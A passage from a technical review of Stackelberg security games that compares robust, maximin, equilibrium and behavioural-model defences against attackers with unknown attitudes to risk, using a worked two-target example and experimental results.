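The tolerances are also the only sources of error in the method. BeRRA always rounds the coverage of an unattractive target up to a level that has passed the test, so rounding can use slightly too many guards but cannot leave the target exposed. The mixed-integer program has no such guarantee, because its solver may stop far from the best coverage without any sign of this.

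### Attackers who seek risk

To plan against risk-seeking attackers, Qian and colleagues change only the linear test. A convex curve gets steeper as payoffs rise, so the slope conditions become

ε ≤ s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ s_(I−1)

and the rest of BeRRA stays the same. The straight line is also convex, so the risk-neutral attacker belongs to this family too.

In the two-target example, target 2 has the largest prize, and some risk-seeking attacker will choose it unless it is permanently guarded. Target 1 now appeals most to the risk-neutral attacker, who seeks risk least. It stays out of the possible attack set if he strictly prefers target 2, that is, if 2 − 3c₂ > 1 − 2c₁. The defender can therefore leave target 1 with much less protection than before. The table compares the smallest coverages for the two families.

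| Guaranteed payoff | Against risk-averse attackers | Guards | Against risk-seeking attackers | Guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | (0.55, 0.55) | 1.1 | (0.325, 0.55) | 0.875 |
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 |

Against risk-seeking attackers, the coverage of target 1 must be slightly above the figure in the table. With one guard, the defender can use any coverage of target 2 below 0.6, so her guaranteed payoff of 2c₂ − 1 can approach 0.2 but not reach it. At exactly (0.4, 0.6), the risk-neutral attacker is indifferent between the targets. Because ties are broken against the defender, he attacks target 1, and her guaranteed payoff drops to −5.6.

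In this example, the defender gains nothing from knowing that the attacker does not seek risk. The even split guarantees her 0 against any attacker who prefers more to less, whatever the shape of his utility curve, and no other coverage guarantees her more against risk-averse attackers alone. Knowing that he is not risk-averse raises her guarantee by almost 0.2. In the three-target game, knowing that he does not seek risk is useful, because an attacker with a strong enough taste for risk would go for the prize of 30 at target C, and a defender who could not rule him out would have to give C more protection.

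Qian also applies the algorithm to attackers with an S-shaped curve, which is convex for losses and concave for gains, as in prospect theory. The slopes then rise up to a payoff of zero and fall after it. Qian leaves out prospect theory's distortion of probabilities. The algorithm could probably handle this distortion if the defender knew it and extra coverage still made a target less attractive, because only the weights in the linear test would change. In the two-target example, S-shaped curves lead to the same even split as concave ones, because the only loss in the game is −1 and the curve's convexity for losses therefore has no effect.

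### How close to the edge

The defender's guarantee can approach 0.2 but never reach it. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all Stackelberg games a leader can adjust her strategy to get close to her best payoff even if ties go against her. It also warns that a leader who gets too close may suffer if the follower accepts a slightly worse result for himself, perhaps by mistake. At a coverage of (0.401, 0.599), the risk-neutral attacker averages 0.203 at target 2 and 0.198 at target 1. If he gives up 0.005 by attacking target 1, the defender's average falls from about 0.2 to about −5.6.

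*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) deals with this danger, and uses almost the same name as Qian and colleagues for a different idea. The leader knows the follower's payoffs but assumes that he may choose any response whose payoff is within some margin of his best, and she prepares for the one that is worst for her. In the two-target example, with a margin of 0.1 and a risk-neutral attacker, she has to make target 2 worth more than 0.1 more to him than target 1. That limits target 2's coverage to just under 0.58, and her guaranteed payoff approaches 0.16.

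A defence that is robust to an attacker's mistakes may not be robust to his risk aversion, or the reverse. A coverage of about (0.42, 0.58) protects the defender from small mistakes by a risk-neutral attacker, but an attacker whose utility curve is half as steep above a payoff of 1 would prefer target 1 and leave her with about −5.4. The even split protects her from every risk-averse attacker who makes no mistakes, and a risk-neutral attacker would have to give up 0.5 to strike target 1. But an attacker who sees hardly any difference between payoffs of 1 and 2 would lose almost nothing by striking target 1, which would leave her with an average of −4.5. Each further percentage point of coverage that she moves from target 2 to target 1 lowers her expected payoff by 0.02 if he strikes target 2, and increases the utility he would lose by mistakenly striking target 1.

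## What the robust defence gains, what it costs and when it changes nothing

A defender who adopts the robust coverage loses some payoff if the attacker turns out to be risk-neutral. In the two-target example, the loss is small and the gain is large. When the two players' payoffs are exactly opposed, she gains nothing, because the robust coverage is the same as the maximin coverage.

### The price in the two-target example

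The table gives the defender's average payoff from three ways of using her one guard.

| Coverage | Worst risk-averse attacker | Risk-neutral attacker | Attacker who always picks her worst target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (0.4, 0.6) | −5.6 | 0.2 | −5.6 |
| Maximin (0.846, 0.154) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Robust (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |

Against a risk-neutral attacker, the equilibrium coverage earns the defender 0.2 and the even split earns her 0, so she gives up 0.2 by choosing the even split. If the attacker is risk-averse with probability p, the equilibrium coverage earns 0.2 − 5.8p on average and the even split still earns 0, so the even split is better once p exceeds about 3.4 per cent.

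Even the 0.2 is optimistic, because the defender gets it only if the attacker settles a tie in her favour. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied a computer network protected by decoys and compared the defender's equilibrium payoff with her payoff against a very slightly noisy attacker. Such an attacker divides his attacks equally among tied targets, so the equilibrium payoff is too high by the difference between her best payoff among those targets and her average payoff across them. They scored the network's weaknesses on two versions of a standard severity scale. With one version, five targets tied and the equilibrium payoff was about half a point too high, while with the other, nine tied and it was about 17 points too high. In the two-target example the error is 0.2 − (−2.7) = 2.9.

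A tiny shift of coverage breaks the tie only if the attacker never errs. Suppose a risk-neutral attacker follows quantal response with λ = 10, so that when one of two targets is better by 0.5, he chooses it more than 99 times in 100. With coverage (0.41, 0.59), he still strikes target 1 in 38 per cent of attacks, and the defender averages about −2, compared with −0.03 at the even split.

The defender can also get partial protection by moving part of the way to the even split. The last column below shows how many times steeper, on average, the attacker's utility curve has to be between −1 and 1 than between 1 and 2 before he prefers target 1.

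| Coverage | If he strikes target 2 | If he strikes target 1 | Steepness needed for target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.60) | 0.20 | −5.60 | more than 1 |
| (0.42, 0.58) | 0.16 | −5.38 | more than 1.3 |
| (0.45, 0.55) | 0.10 | −5.05 | more than 2.25 |
| (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 | −4.72 | more than 6 |
| (0.49, 0.51) | 0.02 | −4.61 | more than 12 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | −4.50 | no curve is enough |

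Giving up half as much payoff as the fully robust defence does protects the defender against every attacker whose curve is less than 2.25 times as steep. The final step, from 0.49 to 0.50, lowers her payoff by 0.02 and stops only very unusual attackers, but it is still worth taking if the chance of meeting one is above about 1 in 230, because the loss at target 1 is so large. In a game with milder losses, a defender might reasonably stop earlier or minimise her largest regret, which is a less cautious goal.

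The even split does worse than the maximin coverage if the attacker strikes target 1 for a reason the payoffs leave out, such as a grudge. The defender then averages −4.5 instead of −0.69.

### Tests on random games

Qian and colleagues tested BeRRA on games with random payoffs. They drew the defender's payoff at a covered target and the attacker's at an uncovered one between 11 and 40, and the other two between −11 and −40. To make the two players' interests more or less opposed, they then mixed each attacker payoff with the negative of the defender's:

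a(i, covered) = −α × d(i, covered) + √(1 − α²) × (the attacker's own random draw)

and did the same for uncovered targets. With α = 0 the sizes of the two players' payoffs are unrelated, and with α = 1 the game is zero-sum.

Their first experiment compared BeRRA with the solver for the mixed-integer program. The games had one guard and only two or three targets, because the solver was too slow for larger games. The table shows the results for three targets, averaged over 20 games for each value of α.

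| α | Defender's payoff, BeRRA | Defender's payoff, solver | Seconds, BeRRA | Seconds, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | −5.69 | 1.75 | 863 |
| 0.4 | −5.84 | −6.75 | 1.53 | 959 |
| 0.8 | −6.96 | −7.24 | 1.10 | 1,120 |
| 1 | −7.64 | −7.64 | 0.27 | 859 |

With two targets and α = 0, the gap was smaller, 3.41 against 3.18. Twenty games is a small sample, but the direction of the difference is not in doubt, because BeRRA can fall short of the best coverage only by its tolerance. With half as many guards as targets, BeRRA's running time grew almost in proportion to the number of targets, and it solved games with 50 targets in about two minutes.

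The second set of experiments bears more directly on whether a defender should care about risk. Qian and colleagues compared four coverages of 50 targets: the robust, maximin and equilibrium coverages, and one computed by a method that lets each attacker payoff vary within a range. They varied the number of guards from 10 to 40 with α = 0, then varied α with 20 guards. The attacker always struck whichever target in the possible attack set was worst for the defender. The robust coverage did best, followed by the range method, the maximin coverage and the equilibrium coverage.

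The robust coverage is defined as the one that does best in this test, so it was certain to come first, and its wide margin is the more useful finding. The equilibrium coverage came last, behind even the maximin coverage, which uses no information about the attacker.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the worst case with their "average case", in which the attacker picks at random from the possible attack set, and the order stayed much the same. This is a weak stand-in for a population of attackers, because a target that only an attacker with a bizarre utility curve would choose counts as much as one that nearly everyone would choose. At (0.49, 0.51) in the two-target example, both targets are in the set, so the test would give the defender (0.02 − 4.61) / 2, or about −2.3, although only a very strange attacker would strike target 1. Drawing utility curves at random from a plausible range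 would be a better test.

Later runs of the same simulations also measured how much the defender gives up by using the robust coverage. Against a risk-neutral attacker, the robust coverage earned only a little less than the equilibrium coverage, while the equilibrium coverage lost heavily against the worst risk-averse attacker. The same ranking held for risk-seeking attackers and for those with S-shaped curves. For S-shaped attackers, the runs also included a defence computed for one particular prospect-theory curve. It did about as badly as the equilibrium coverage, so knowing that the attacker's curve was S-shaped was of little use to a defender who assumed the wrong S-shaped curve.

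### Why ranges of payoffs are too loose

The second-best method in these tests comes from *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013). It assumes that the defender knows only the lowest and highest possible values of each of the attacker's payoffs. Each target therefore has a lowest and a highest possible average payoff for the attacker. He can be sure of an average of at least R, the largest of the lowest averages, so he might attack any target whose highest average is at least R. The defender chooses the coverage that gives her the best worst-case result over these targets. Like BeRRA, the algorithm guesses a payoff for the defender and calculates the fewest guards needed to guarantee it.

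This approach suits a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values a target. It describes an unknown attitude to risk poorly because it lets each payoff vary separately, while a single utility curve converts all the payoffs and preserves their order. In the earlier example of two equally covered targets, ranges of 1 made the worse target a possible choice because the attacker's highest average payoff there, 0.5, is above the lowest at the better target, −0.5.

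In the two-target example, capture costs the attacker 1 at either target. A curve must give both captures the same utility, while ranges allow capture to be mild at one target and terrible at the other. If each payoff can vary by w in either direction, target 1 stays out of consideration only while the coverage of target 2 is below (3 − 2w) / 5. The defender's result depends entirely on w:

| w | Coverage of target 2 (just below) | Guarantee if the ranges are right | Guarantee against every risk-averse attacker |
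|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 | −5.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

With w = 0.25 the defender ends up at the even split. A smaller w leaves target 1 exposed, and a larger one wastes guard time there. She can't tell from the payoffs that 0.25 is right, and would have to solve the problem with utility curves to find out. Qian and colleagues tested this method generously, trying widths from 1 to 20 and keeping whichever did best, but the robust coverage still beat it.

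The range method is much faster than BeRRA because it needs only simple arithmetic, while BeRRA solves linear problems. Kiekintveld and colleagues used it to solve games with 10,000 targets in half the time that a mixed-integer program took to solve games with 300. In 200 random games, they also found that the method lowered the defender's payoff only slightly when the attacker's payoffs were exactly what she had first assumed. BeRRA takes the attacker's payoffs as known, so a defender who is unsure of both those payoffs and his attitude to risk has a use for both methods.

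### When the payoffs are opposed

Qian and colleagues prove that the robust and maximin coverages are the same in every zero-sum game. Under any coverage, the attacker's average payoff at target i is A(i) = −D(i), where D(i) is the defender's average payoff, so the target that is best for him on average is worst for her. The risk-neutral attacker, who belongs to the risk-averse family, strikes that target. The defender's worst target is therefore always in the possible attack set. Her guaranteed payoff is then the smallest D(i) over all the targets, which is also what the maximin coverage maximises.

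In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium coverage is also a maximin coverage. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) points out that the best mixture to commit to in a two-player zero-sum game is a maximin one. The range method also gives a maximin coverage if its ranges contain the payoffs that make the game zero-sum. The proof only needs the family of attackers to include the risk-neutral one, so it also works when the other attackers have risk-seeking or S-shaped utility curves.

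The theorem applies to the two-target example if the attacker's payoffs stay the same and the defender's are their opposites. She then gets 1 if the attacked target is covered, and −1 at target 1 or −2 at target 2 if it is not. Every method gives (0.4, 0.6) as the best coverage, and she averages −0.2 whichever target is attacked. A risk-averse attacker still prefers target 1, but his preference no longer hurts her.

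In the simulations, the gap closes as α rises, and at α = 1 the four coverages do equally well. BeRRA runs much faster at α = 1 than at α = 0.9999, because in a zero-sum game almost every target is in the possible attack set and the algorithm has almost no coverage left to lower.

A defender whose game is roughly zero-sum can limit how much she could gain from robustness. Suppose she multiplies the attacker's payoffs by the positive number that brings them closest to the negatives of her own, and each then lies within e of that negative. A risk-neutral attacker's choice leaves her at most 2e better off than an attack on her worst target would. So no coverage can guarantee her more than the maximin payoff plus 2e, and the equilibrium coverage guarantees her at least the maximin payoff minus 2e. If e is small compared with the losses she fears, she can ignore the attacker's attitude to risk.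 In the original two-target example e is above 6, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

The theorem assumes that the attacker may be risk-neutral. Suppose the defender in the zero-sum version knows that the attacker's curve is at most half as steep above a payoff of 1 as below it. She can then raise the coverage of target 1 to just under 4/9, and he will still prefer to attack that target. She averages about −0.11, compared with −0.2 from the maximin coverage. To gain anything, she needs to know that he is risk-averse by at least some definite amount. Knowing only that his curve bends somewhere doesn't help, because it could still be almost straight.

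The defender gains because the game is no longer zero-sum when the attacker's payoffs are measured in utility. At coverage (0.42, 0.58), an attacker whose utility curve is half as steep above 1 gets a utility of 0.16 from target 1 and 0.05 from target 2. The defender's average payoffs are −0.16 and −0.26, so both would rather he struck target 1. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) makes the general point that a zero-sum game can stop being zero-sum once the players dislike risk, so one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

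### What to check before relying on it

In these simulations, a computer played the attacker and chose his target without error, from payoffs that the defender also knew exactly. The experiments therefore show how much a defender loses if attackers are risk-averse in the way the model assumes, but not whether real attackers are. Yang et al. and Nguyen et al. had already tested defences based on quantal response against hundreds of paid players. Eleven years after BeRRA, Sinha still writes that the effect of players' attitudes to uncertain payoffs on a leader's commitment is underexplored.

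The random payoffs may also exaggerate the benefit. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, showed that if payoffs at unguarded targets are independent and random, a single guard is enough to make the defender's expected loss shrink towards zero as the number of targets grows. This is probably because, among many targets, there is usually one that attracts the attacker but matters little to the defender, so she can let him attack it. That plan works well only if he chooses that target, which a risk-averse attacker may not do.

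Krever and colleagues built more realistic games from public data. In a game based on infrastructure in Manhattan's Chinatown, with guards who each protect one target, the defender averaged −0.43 with realistic values and −0.21 with random ones. In a game based on elephant movements in a Cameroonian park, she averaged −0.39 and −0.30. When a patrol could protect several targets, however, two of the three random versions of the park game were slightly harder for her than the realistic one. In the Chinatown game, the attacker's value for a target is the defender's loss there, raised if the target is near an escape point, so the players' interests are strongly opposed. A planner with payoffs like these should probably expect less from the robust coverage than the 2015 simulations suggest.

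A defender can check with little computation whether her current schedule is vulnerable to risk-averse attackers. She runs BeRRA's linear test on it, solving one problem per target, to find the targets that some risk-averse attacker would choose, and looks at what she would lose at each. If the worst of these losses is close to what she planned for, she has no reason to change the schedule.

If the defender adopts the robust coverage, she should repeat the calculation with slightly different payoffs. The even split in the two-target example depends on capture being exactly as bad for the attacker at both targets. Suppose his payoff from capture at target 1 is −0.9 instead of −1. At the even split, he then prefers target 1 if his utility curve is more than ten times as steep between −1 and −0.9 as between 1 and 2, and the defender's guarantee falls from 0 to −4.5. Moving the guard a little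 further towards target 1 does not restore it. As long as target 2 has any coverage, a sufficiently risk-averse attacker strikes target 1, because he cares about almost nothing except avoiding the worst outcome, which is now capture at target 2.

BeRRA would then choose the maximin coverage, which guarantees −0.69, and the price of robustness against a risk-neutral attacker would rise from 0.2 to about 0.88. Few planners would accept that loss to guard against such an extreme attacker. The defender could exclude him by limiting how much steeper the curve can be at one end than at the other. This limit is a linear condition on the slopes, so she can add it to BeRRA's test.

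## Computing a defence when more is known about the attacker

BeRRA works when the planner knows only that the attacker does not seek risk. She may also have a limit on how risk-averse he can be, a list of likely attackers with probabilities, a record of earlier choices, or an expert who can answer questions. In the two-target example, extra knowledge about a risk-averse attacker can raise her average by at most 0.2 per attack, the gap between the even split and the equilibrium coverage. She can lose more than 5 by acting on a false belief about him, so the reliability of her knowledge matters more than its precision.

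### A limit on risk aversion

Suppose the planner is confident that the attacker's utility function is u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a, with a somewhere between 0 and a limit A, and that he has to attack something. If she uses the whole guard, so that c₁ = 1 − c₂, he prefers target 2 when

c₂ / (1 − c₂) < (1 − e^(−3a)) / (1 − e^(−2a))

The right side falls from 1.5 towards 1 as a grows. The most risk-averse attacker in the range therefore determines how much coverage target 2 can have, and every less risk-averse attacker also prefers target 2. The defender sets a equal to A and raises c₂ to just below the level at which the most risk-averse attacker would be indifferent. The last column of the table gives the chance of meeting an attacker beyond the limit at which this coverage does no better than the even split.

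| Limit on a | Coverage of target 2 | Guaranteed payoff | Average if he is beyond the limit | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.600 | 0.200 | −5.60 | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.573 | 0.146 | −5.30 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.103 | −5.07 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.047 | −4.76 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.008 | −4.54 | 0.2% |
| None | 0.500 | 0 | | |

A loose limit raises the guarantee only slightly. The guarantee rises by 0.008 if the planner learns that a is at most 2, and by 0.047 if the limit is 1. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.25 adds another 0.10, but a planner should prefer the resulting defence to the even split only if they are at least 97 per cent sure of the tighter limit.

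The exact shape of the curve matters less than the formula suggests. Let p be the chance of success at which the attacker is indifferent between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. For any rising curve, he prefers target 2 exactly when

c₂ < 1 / (1 + p)

For a risk-neutral attacker, p is two thirds, which gives a coverage of 0.6. For an attacker with a = 1, p is 0.91. A planner who believes that the attacker would accept the gamble at 91 per cent can therefore use the coverage for a = 1, even if the attacker's utility curve is not exponential.

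Larger games contain more payoffs, so one number no longer describes the attacker. The planner can then put the limit into BeRRA's linear test. Besides requiring the slopes to fall from left to right, she requires

sⱼ ≤ κⱼ × sⱼ₊₁

where κⱼ is the ratio of the same two slopes on the exponential curve with a = A. Every curve whose risk aversion stays within the limit passes this test. A few others may pass as well, which makes the defence slightly too cautious but leaves no gap in it. The rest of BeRRA is unchanged, because the proof by Qian and colleagues covers this family too.

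The method fails abruptly when the limit is wrong. An attacker with a = 0.3 is hardly different from one with a = 0.25, but if the defender uses the coverage for a limit of 0.25, he strikes target 1 and her average payoff is −5.3. She can leave a margin by moving more coverage to target 1, which lowers her average payoff by 0.02 for each percentage point moved.

### Probabilities for different attackers

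If the planner can list the kinds of attacker she may face and give each a probability, she can maximise her average over them. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Each kind, called a type, has its own utility function, and all of them face the same coverage. If type t has probability pₜ and strikes target iₜ(c) when the coverage is c, she solves

maximise over c: p₁ × D(i₁(c)) + p₂ × D(i₂(c)) + … + p_k × D(i_k(c))

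The direct method considers every combination of targets that the attacker types might choose, and solves a linear program for each to find the best coverage that produces those choices. With n targets and k types there are n^k combinations, so ten targets and six types require a million linear programs. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. DOBSS, a widely used algorithm, avoids going through every combination separately by giving each pair of a target and a type its own 0-or-1 variable, just as ERASER uses such variables to mark a single attacked target. Ten targets and six types then need 60 of these variables, though the solver may still have to try many combinations of their values.

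When attacker types differ in their risk attitudes, each type's utilities are fixed numbers, so the program stays linear apart from these variables. Suppose 60 per cent of attackers are risk-neutral, 39 per cent have a = 0.25 and 1 per cent have a = 1. The table gives the defender's average in the two-target example, with ties broken in her favour.

| Coverage | Types that strike target 1 | Defender's average |
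|---|---|---|
| (0.400, 0.600) | a = 0.25 and a = 1 | −2.12 |
| (0.427, 0.573) | a = 1 | 0.091 |
| (0.476, 0.524) | None | 0.047 |
| (0.500, 0.500) | None | 0 |

The defender chooses (0.427, 0.573) and accepts that one attacker in a hundred will strike target 1. If the share of attackers with a = 1 were above 1.8 per cent, she would do better to plan for them too by choosing (0.476, 0.524). Her best choice therefore depends on the share of the rarest type, about which she has the least evidence. Even if she could tell the type of every past attacker, she would need a record of about 165 attacks, none by the rare type, to be 95 per cent confident that its share is below 1.8 per cent. Few defenders outside wildlife protection and petty crime have records that long.

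### Doubtful probabilities

Ananthanarayanan and Kroer (2022), in *Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to*, consider a leader who doubts her own probabilities. She specifies a set P of distributions over attackers that she considers possible, and solves

maximise over c: the smallest, over the distributions p in P, of her average payoff under p

If P contains a single distribution, this is the Bayesian game. If P contains every distribution that puts all its weight on one type, the defender protects herself against the worst type, as BeRRA does. A set between these extremes lets her be somewhat cautious without assuming the worst about every attacker.

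In the example with three types, suppose the defender puts the probability of the most risk-averse type at 1 per cent, but it could be as high as 3 per cent, with the extra weight taken from the other two. At a coverage of (0.427, 0.573), she gets −0.018 under the worst distribution in this set. At (0.476, 0.524), she gets 0.047 under every distribution in the set, so she chooses that coverage instead.

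Ananthanarayanan and Kroer prove that a best commitment exists for a broad range of sets, provided that ties are broken in the leader's favour. Her payoff can jump when a type switches targets, but under this rule she gets the higher of the two values at the jump, so the maximum is attained.

They also study a set built from data. The leader starts with a few observed attackers and includes every distribution within some distance θ of the observed one. The distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the attackers costs that share times how far their utility functions have to change. The set contains infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces the inner problem to a search for one number, λ, the price of a unit of change. In the simplest version the leader solves

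maximise over c and λ ≥ 0: the average of w₁, …, w_k, minus λ × θ

where wⱼ is the smallest value, over all possible utility functions u, of her payoff against u plus λ times the distance from observed attacker j to u. An imaginary opponent may turn each observed attacker into a more harmful one but has to pay for the change.

The algorithm starts with only the observed utility functions. It solves a mixed-integer program, finds the utility function that most violates the solution, adds it to the list and solves again, until it finds no violation. In tests on an inspection game with up to 126 leader actions and up to six observed attackers, the running time rose steeply with the number of observed attackers, but the size of θ made little difference. These games are in normal form, with every posting listed as a separate action, and using the compact structure of security games is left for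 future work.

In the two-target example, a little doubt about the attackers is enough to remove almost all of the gain. Suppose every observed attacker was risk-neutral, and the planner measures the distance between two attackers by the difference in their a. With θ = 0.001, she puts a coverage of about 0.58 on target 2 and can count on an average of 0.13. With θ = 0.01, which allows one attacker in a hundred to have an a of 1, she puts about 0.54 there and can count on less than 0.01, so the even split would serve her about as well.

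If the planner measures the distance payoff by payoff and allows any table of payoffs, the set will include attackers that no utility curve could produce, which is also a problem with ranges of payoffs. She can probably exclude these attackers by requiring a concave curve, since the conditions for concavity are linear and the algorithm allows linear conditions on the utility functions.

### Best responses to fitted models

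A planner who has records of how people choose can fit one of the behavioural models and compute the best coverage against it. Yang and colleagues built algorithms to compute this coverage for prospect theory and for quantal response.

Against a prospect-theory attacker, the program looks like ERASER with the attacker's prospect in place of his average payoff:

0 ≤ k − prospect(i) ≤ (1 − qᵢ) × M

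The program is hard to solve because the prospect contains the distorted probability of meeting a guard, which is a curved function of the coverage. Yang and colleagues approximate the curve with five straight pieces that stay within 0.03 of it, and add 0-or-1 variables that force the pieces to fill up in order. This gives a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve. In a cautious version, the defence also accounts for an attack on any target whose prospect is within a margin of the best one.

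This defence is as fragile as the equilibrium it replaces. With the usual parameters, the best coverage in the two-target example is about (0.42, 0.58), and the defender averages 0.16. With the parameters that Yang and colleagues estimated from their players, it is (0.39, 0.61), which protects target 1 less than the equilibrium does. She then averages 0.22 if the estimate is right, but if the attacker is risk-neutral or risk-averse, he strikes target 1 and she averages −5.7. When a model predicts one choice for certain, her best coverage is at the point where the model's attacker is indifferent between the targets, and the fitted parameters only determine where that point is.

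Quantal response avoids the edge because every target has some chance of attack. The defender solves

maximise over c: q₁(c) × D(1) + … + q_n(c) × D(n)

where qᵢ(c) is the probability that he strikes target i. The coverage appears inside exponentials in both the top and the bottom of each fraction, so the problem can have several peaks. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, BRQR, climbs to a local peak from 300 random starting points and keeps the best, which usually works but proves nothing about the highest peak. In the two-target example, the coverage of target 1 is about 0.85 when λ = 0.76 and about 0.56 when λ = 5. A planner who has the wrong λ therefore has the wrong schedule, though her losses grow gradually as her estimate gets worse.

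### Tests with human players

Yang and colleagues tested these defences against human attackers in a first study in 2011, *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, and in the larger study of 2013. For the 2013 study they generated 1,000 random games with eight targets, sorted them into four groups by features such as how far the players' interests conflict, and picked one game from each group in which the rival defences differed. They took three more games from earlier work and computed ten defences for each of the seven. Each participant played 40 rounds and learned the results only at the end, so that early luck would not affect later choices. Participants earned an average bonus of 1.45 dollars.

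Three defences used quantal response. Each beat the maximin coverage in all seven games, and the equilibrium coverage, computed with DOBSS, in six, by margins too large to attribute to chance. They also beat the prospect-theory defence with estimated parameters in all seven games, clearly in six. The cautious version of the prospect-theory defence with the usual parameters came closest to them, and they clearly beat it in only four games. They clearly beat COBRA in five. COBRA is an older algorithm that prepares for any choice within a fixed margin of the attacker's best.

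The published coverages and choices for the first of the seven games show where the differences come from. The table gives the defender's average over the players' choices.

| Defence, first game | Defender's average |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −1.59 |
| Prospect theory, usual parameters | −0.76 |
| Maximin | −0.55 |
| COBRA | −0.38 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.21 |

The equilibrium coverage made all eight targets worth about 1.65 to the attacker. He was assumed to break ties in the defender's favour, which meant choosing target 6, where the defender would average 2.67. Only 23 per cent of players chose it. The largest group, 36 per cent, chose target 8, which had a coverage of 7 per cent and a prize of only 2, and where the defender averaged −4. Target 8 also had by far the smallest spread of payoffs, which a risk-averse attacker would be expected to prefer. But 17 per cent chose target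 1, which had the widest spread, so no single attitude to risk explains the pattern.

COBRA failed in a similar way in the second game. It left a target uncovered because several others had higher averages, although a successful attack there gave the attacker 1 and the defender −6. Without coverage, the target was a sure gain for the attacker, and 14 per cent of players attacked it.

Yang and colleagues responded with a variant of quantal response that gives the least-covered target extra weight. With the fitted weight, the model predicts that players are about twice as likely to choose that target as they would be based on its average payoff alone. In an experiment with 80 people and four new games, the variant did clearly better in the two games where ordinary quantal response had left a target with a heavy loss almost unguarded. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the defender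 could lose only 1 at the least-covered target.

Quantal response and the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker predicted the players' favourite target equally well, since both predict the target with the highest average payoff. Quantal response was better at predicting how the remaining choices were spread. The distance between the predicted and actual distributions of choices, where 0 is a perfect match, was about 0.22 for quantal response, 0.76 for the rational attacker and 0.81 for prospect theory with the usual parameters.

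### A rival that fits no model

Quantal response soon had a competitor that needed no data about the attacker. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced MATCH, which assumes that the attacker maximises his average payoff but limits the damage if he does not. Whenever he picks a worse target, the defender may lose at most β times as much as he does. If v is her result when he chooses his best target, which is worth k to him, MATCH maximises v subject to

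v − D(i) ≤ β × (k − A(i))

for every target i. Pita and colleagues set β to 1.

In the two-target example, MATCH with β = 1 gives a coverage of about (0.72, 0.28). Every risk-averse attacker chooses target 2, which has less coverage and a larger prize, and the defender then averages −0.44. Against a noisy attacker with λ = 0.76 she averages −0.81, compared with −0.69 from the best response to him and −1.8 from the even split. MATCH therefore achieves most of the fitted model's improvement over the even split without knowing λ. However, the schedule depends heavily on β, since β = 9 gives the even split, and the method includes no rule for choosing β.

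Pita and colleagues ran 5,956 games with 253 people. MATCH also beat BRQR in a comparison on more than 100 sets of payoffs. *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) describes a follow-up on 15 of these sets where MATCH had won clearly. The researchers re-estimated λ separately for each set, and MATCH still won. The test was hard for BRQR because it used only sets where BRQR had already lost, but the result raised a fair question about whether fitting a model of the attacker was worthwhile.

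Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment with 547 people and 11,102 games to compare MATCH with the best defence against attackers who follow their weighted-sum version of quantal response. They used 22 sets of payoffs, chosen so that the defences would differ. The table shows for how many sets one method was better by a statistically significant margin.

| Test | Fitted model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
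|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH replaced the attacker's average payoff with the weighted sum and used a β tuned by simulating attackers from the fitted model. It therefore depended on the same data. The small remaining gap suggests that the description of the attacker mattered more than the choice between a best response and a robust rule.

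The 27 experts were current or former members of an elite unit of Israeli military intelligence. Their choices were closer to maximising the average payoff than those of the online workers (λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77), but they were far from perfectly rational. The fitted model beat the equilibrium coverage in all 22 sets, clearly in 19 of them. Of the participants in these studies, the experts are the closest to professional attackers, though they too were playing a computer game.

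With 24 targets and nine guards, a defence computed with the weights from the smaller game still did better than MATCH, and new weights estimated from only 388 choices widened the lead noticeably. The new weight on coverage was about 50% higher than in the smaller game, so weights carried from one setting to another are likely to be inaccurate.

Quantal response predictions also depend on how the planner lists the targets. At the even split with λ = 0.76, the model predicts that 41 per cent of attacks will hit target 1. If target 2 is a terminal with two doors behind the same guard, and the planner lists each door separately, the prediction falls to 25 per cent, although nothing about the attacker or the terminal has changed. *Choices Are Not Independent* (Mai and Sinha, 2022) addresses this with a model in which the attacker first picks a group of similar targets and then one target within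 it. Its algorithm divides the guards among the groups, solves each group separately and combines the results to within a known error. So far the benefit has been tested in simulation, and the planner still has to decide which targets belong together.

For many defenders, the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe, in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, point out that defenders who model attackers as a list of behavioural types need enough records to estimate either each type's parameters or the probabilities of the types. They instead use a single model with a range around each target's attractiveness, which can be wide where there are few records.

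### Questions worth asking

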